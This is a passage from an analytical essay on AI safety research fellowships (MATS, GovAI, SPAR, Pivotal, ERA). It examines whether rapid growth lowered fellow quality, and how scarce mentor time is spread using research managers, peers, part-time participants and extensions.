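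The number of fellows the mentors offered to take is still missing. The figure of 120 that MATS announced in advance looks more like a budget or a plan than the total number of places mentors offered, but that is only a guess.

### Did growth lower the standard?

Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows showed no sustained decline from summer 2024 to winter 2026. If MATS had been running short of good applicants, larger cohorts should have had weaker fellows. Mentors rate each fellow out of 10 on skill in the subject and in carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its aims. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter, 7.16 for summer 2025 and 7.52 for winter 2026. The share of fellows who averaged 8 or more ranged from 22% to 40% and was highest in winter 2026. Summer 2026, the largest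 round, had no ratings yet.

The analysis concludes that the applicant pool probably limits the quality of fellows, because ratings barely moved when MATS changed how it selected people. That is possible, but ratings would also stay flat if mentors judged fellows against what they had come to expect from MATS, or if each round's new mentors had different standards. The four scores also mostly rise and fall together, so a mentor who likes a fellow probably rates them higher on everything. The ratings are decent evidence that growth hasn't left mentors disappointed with their fellows, but weaker evidence about whether fellows are as good as before.

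In November 2025, Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagreed about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which owns the Berkeley campus where MATS held its winter 2023–24 round. They were discussing Kidd's post. *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that funders had held back young organisations for fear of diluting the field, while the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size every year. Kidd said in the discussion that MATS's bar had risen with every round for four years. Habryka replied that the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several rounds, and that he had assumed MATS knew this and accepted it in order to have larger cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

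Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed to the falling acceptance rates, and said that mentors' ratings, fellows' later jobs and scores on a standard programming test had consistently improved. He believed Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical work to experiments, and thought it was good that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy.

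The acceptance rates are weak evidence for Kidd's view. Habryka worried that a prestigious programme attracts people who learn to look good by its measures, and the acceptance rate of such a programme would also fall. The programming test is doubtful evidence too, since MATS later found that scores on it predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Mentors' average ratings for the three rounds before the argument were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16, so they neither improved steadily, as Kidd's view would suggest, nor declined steadily, as Habryka's would.

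Habryka argued that ratings would be good because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted people skilled at machine learning, and had found them such people. Kidd said this was basically right and called it a strength. A MATS mentor in the discussion had found most projects at the latest poster session shallow, and had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

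Kidd and Habryka largely disagreed about what a fellow is for. At MATS the choice of mentors decides that, because mentors pick people like those they would hire. The purpose of a fellow also affects how scarce suitable mentors are. Kidd counts a mentor as good if the selection committee rates their research highly, and by that standard MATS found about 100 for one summer. Habryka said that even most of the mentors whose research he admires don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. If fellows need to learn that from a mentor, MATS has far fewer suitable mentors than the roughly 100 it counted.

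## How programmes get more from each hour of mentor time

A programme that can't find more suitable mentors can try to use less of their time on each fellow. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy and runs three-month fellowships, seems to have needed to do this. The 5% acceptance rate that came up in Berggren's thread came from GovAI. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, gave the figure in a May 2023 comment on *AI strategy career pipeline* (Stein-Perlman, 2023). He said GovAI was getting far more strong applications than it had places for. He wanted to expand, but he didn't say whether supervision, money or staff was the obstacle.

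Others in the discussion did name obstacles. Stein-Perlman thought the main one was that organisations weren't prioritising early-career people, with funding and mentorship as lesser causes. Peter Wildeford said that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, couldn't run its own fellowship that year because it lacked capacity and money, and that much of its operations staff had been supporting ERA instead.

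Another commenter, Marcel D, complained that organisations valued mentorship so highly that they dismissed any proposal without it. He or she had an idea for a project that might take more than 15 interns and junior researchers, overseen by less than one full-time experienced researcher. Forty hours a week shared among 15 people is 2.7 hours each, compared with two hours for the median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24.

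### GovAI from 36 fellows to 81

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it hosted 81 fellows in 2025, 125% more than the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. (Garfinkel's introduction gives 74 for 2025.) The acceptance rate barely reflects this growth because applications also rose, from 9,700 to 18,000. The rate was below half a percent in both years, about a tenth of the 2023 rate.

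GovAI credits the growth to a larger talent team, which reached four people that year. But GovAI also moved to a bigger city, opened a round in Washington, nearly doubled its spending to $11.9 million and increased its research staff from 11 to 17. These changes happened at once, so it is impossible to tell which one made room for the extra fellows.

Part of the increase came from running three cohorts instead of two. The average cohort grew from 18 to 27, so the number of fellows who needed supervision at any one time rose by only half. But GovAI's London cohorts now have 40 to 50 people, according to its 2026 job advert *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. At 1.5 hours of supervision per fellow each week, a cohort of 45 needs about 68 hours, compared with 27 hours for a cohort of 18.

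GovAI finds supervisors, its word for mentors, among its own staff and wider network. The new research manager will help recruit them and pair them with "incoming fellows", which suggests that GovAI, like ERA, admits at least some people before it knows who will supervise them. If so, GovAI has also been able to find more supervisors when it needed them, and on a larger scale than ERA. About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but that figure covers past fellows and can't yet show whether the larger cohorts are as well supervised.

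In summer 2026 GovAI also added a track for people with experience in fields such as communications, events, operations and fundraising, who do a project other than traditional research. An experienced head of communications could supervise one of these projects, so the track can grow without taking time from the researchers who supervise everyone else.

### How much time research managers save

GovAI gives each research manager 10 to 15 fellows. The manager meets them every week and makes sure they set clear goals and timelines, while supervisors are still primarily responsible for feedback on the work.

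In 2023, ERA's research managers estimated how much time they spent on each fellow. The weekly meeting took an hour and preparing for it took half an hour. Each week, feedback on drafts or code took up to half an hour, discussions of ideas and careers up to an hour, and chats in the office or on Slack up to an hour and a half. That adds up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week per fellow, or 9 to 27 hours for a manager with six. Managers also spent two to five hours on each fellow's plans before the programme and an hour or two on the finished work afterwards.

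With 15 fellows, the upper estimate would come to more than 67 hours a week. GovAI's managers also run seminars and events, so they must be working much closer to the lower estimate.

Even 1.5 hours is close to what many fellows get from a mentor. If managers' hours replaced mentors' hours one for one, programmes could roughly double in size with the same mentors. The most encouraging evidence for this comes from Ethan Perez, a mentor with whom MATS tried out the manager role in autumn 2023. A staff member met each of his fellows every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent him a report. Perez said these reports were adding almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

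MATS then made research managers a standard part of its winter 2023–24 round and asked fellows and mentors what they had gained over the ten weeks.

| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours, median | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, average | 21 | 8.9 |
| Extra productive hours, total | 1,200 | 130 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the service, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
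| Value of the service, total | $95,810 | $88,000 |

The totals and averages imply that about 15 mentors answered. A fellow who takes two or three hours of a mentor's time a week uses 20 to 30 hours over the round, so the 130 hours these mentors gained would be enough for four to six more fellows in a cohort of 63. The median mentor gained four hours, which would cover at most a fifth of one fellow's mentoring. In total, fellows gained about nine times as many hours as mentors did.

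The hours saved may understate how much research managers helped mentors, who also reported accomplishing more and put a high price on the service. One mentor said that the manager had helped a fellow write the required reports, which left the mentor free to concentrate on their content. The same mentor learned of small problems in time to deal with them at the next meeting. These benefits improve mentoring but don't necessarily reduce the time it takes. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones because of what fellows had told the research manager, and that probably took more time.

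MATS also asked mentors whether they would have given fellows this help themselves. All who answered thought they could have provided some of it, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, so the research manager mostly gave their fellows extra help. The other 43% probably or almost certainly would have spent the time, so the manager saved them some work. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 14 people, in which case one or two different answers could have erased or reversed the majority.

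Research managers therefore seem to supplement mentors much more than they replace them. This weakens the argument that programmes must be short of mentors because they hire research managers. Programmes might hire them simply because fellows do better work with their help. In the winter round, MATS couldn't have used much of the mentor time saved to add places anyway, because it lacked the money to give most mentors as many fellows as they had asked for.

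The cost of research managers is better evidence that mentor time is scarce. GovAI offers £83,000 to £105,000 a year for a manager who looks after 20 to 30 fellows over two cohorts, which is about £2,800 to £5,250 per fellow. At CERI's old rate of £40 an hour, the same money would buy each fellow at least 70 hours with a mentor. If programmes could buy as many hours from good mentors as they liked at that price, they should probably do that instead of hiring managers. MATS mentors who gained time from research management valued it at an average of $690 an hour, which suggests they would need a lot more than £40 an hour to give up much more of their week. Some of the manager's salary pays for other work, though, including choosing fellows and organising events.

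More experienced managers could take over more of the mentor's job. Some of ERA's fellows thought their managers were too junior, and most got much more from discussing the substance of their research with a mentor. At MATS, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. But a manager with enough experience to judge the research could often be a mentor instead, and ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job.

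The roles of research manager and mentor are starting to overlap. Managers at MATS may now comment on papers or join the research team in a supporting role, according to MATS's job advert *Research Manager*. ERA's advert, *AI Research Managers*, mentions that managers might mentor fellows directly. A programme that hires such people full-time is adding mentors, even if their job title is different.

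Other fellows can also do some of a mentor's work. One MATS fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from the research manager and another fellow. When fellows chose the most valuable part of MATS, 38% chose mentorship and half of the rest chose their peers. Unlike the supply of mentors, the supply of peers grows with the cohort. But peers are most useful when they work in the same building, so a programme that relies on them will need more desks.

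### Three hundred part-time places at SPAR

SPAR is a remote programme, so it needs no office space. Participants work part-time for three months on a project that a mentor has proposed. Kidd said in November 2025 that SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, three times as many as MATS. If mentor time usually limits cohort size, a programme this large should be using very little of it per person.

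Each person's share of mentor time at SPAR seems to be much the same as at full-time programmes. Mentors give between 2 and 10 hours a week and take as many people as they like, or none, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round, which implies roughly 87 in autumn 2025. If the 300 people joined in that round, each project had three or four of them. With one mentor per project, each person would get between half an hour and three hours a week.

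SPAR participants also work fewer hours, 5 to 20 a week, so 300 of them work as many hours as 38 to 150 full-time fellows. A SPAR mentor who splits 6 hours a week among three people, each working 12, would provide ten minutes of mentoring per hour of research. The median MATS fellow gets two hours of mentoring in a 40-hour week, or three minutes per hour. MATS counted only the time mentors spent communicating with fellows, not reading drafts alone, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

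SPAR's size must therefore have other causes. Kidd's explanation was that a programme can grow more easily if it is remote, pays no stipends and accepts part-timers. The first two save office space or money. The third may also help with mentors, because part-time participants let a programme use small amounts of a mentor's time. A researcher with one free hour a week may not have enough time to mentor someone who works full-time, but could guide someone who works one day a week.

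SPAR also accepts less experienced mentors. When it started in 2023, SPAR noted that MATS usually relied on well-established researchers, and proposed that graduate students and some MATS fellows could guide teams of undergraduates. SPAR had about a dozen projects in spring 2023, 46 in spring 2025, and almost three times that many in spring 2026. It did not change its standard for mentors between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Recruiting recent fellows shortens the wait for new mentors from several years to perhaps one, at least for projects close to the fellows' own recent work.

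The governance projects are the most surprising part of this growth, because MATS struggled to find governance mentors in 2023. SPAR had about 45 policy and governance projects in spring 2026. The field had grown by then, but SPAR also asked for as little as two hours a week and would accept mentors whom MATS might have considered too junior. A shortage of governance mentors at one programme may therefore reflect that programme's requirements.

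SPAR still turns people away, and tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places. One participant put the acceptance rate at around 18% in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), though it varied a lot by project. The same participant was first rejected by every project, then heard from two mentors who were surprised that the participant was not on their list. The problem was a misunderstanding about how selection worked, rather than the mentors' time or the applicant's ability, and SPAR's organisers corrected it.

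The quality of the results is harder to judge. SPAR reports that most projects lead to papers or preprints, that major machine learning conferences have accepted some of them, and that some participants have received job offers. Kidd said he would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow, but acknowledged that the comparison might have many confounders. One is time, since SPAR participants work between 60 and 240 hours over twelve weeks and MATS fellows work 480. MATS fellows should therefore accomplish more even if their mentoring is no better. Kidd suggested following the participants of several programmes over time, which would be more informative, especially if it separated people with senior mentors from people with junior ones.

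### Pivotal grows without cutting mentoring

Pivotal, the successor to CHERI, has grown while giving each fellow plenty of mentor time. It went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The 38 places were probably spread over more than one round, since *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cohort of about 25. Each fellow meets one-to-one with a mentor every week and also gets weekly support from a research manager. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

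In 2025, the year it grew so much, Pivotal also began choosing mentors before fellows, as MATS does. Pivotal's *Applications Open* introduced the change, under which applicants apply to particular mentors. Pivotal must therefore have found enough willing mentors for a much larger intake before admitting any fellows.

Pivotal offers fellows up to six months of extra funding, workspace and mentoring after its nine-week programme. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) reports that about 70% of recent fellows had taken this up by November 2025. In a later cohort, Pivotal approved about 90% of extensions.

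These extensions could use more mentor time than the fellowship itself. At an hour a week, the main programme takes 9 hours per fellow and a full extension adds 26. If 70% of 38 fellows stayed for the full six months, their extensions would take about 690 hours, enough for 75 more people to do the basic nine weeks. Some extensions are shorter, though, and mentors may meet fellows less often during them, as they do at MATS.

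Even so, a programme very short of mentor time would be tempted to use the hours that go into extensions for new fellows instead. Pivotal may think that one fellow who finishes a good paper is worth more than several who only start one. Its mentors may also prefer to continue with someone who already knows the project and can help with their research. If so, they would not have given many of the extension hours to new fellows.
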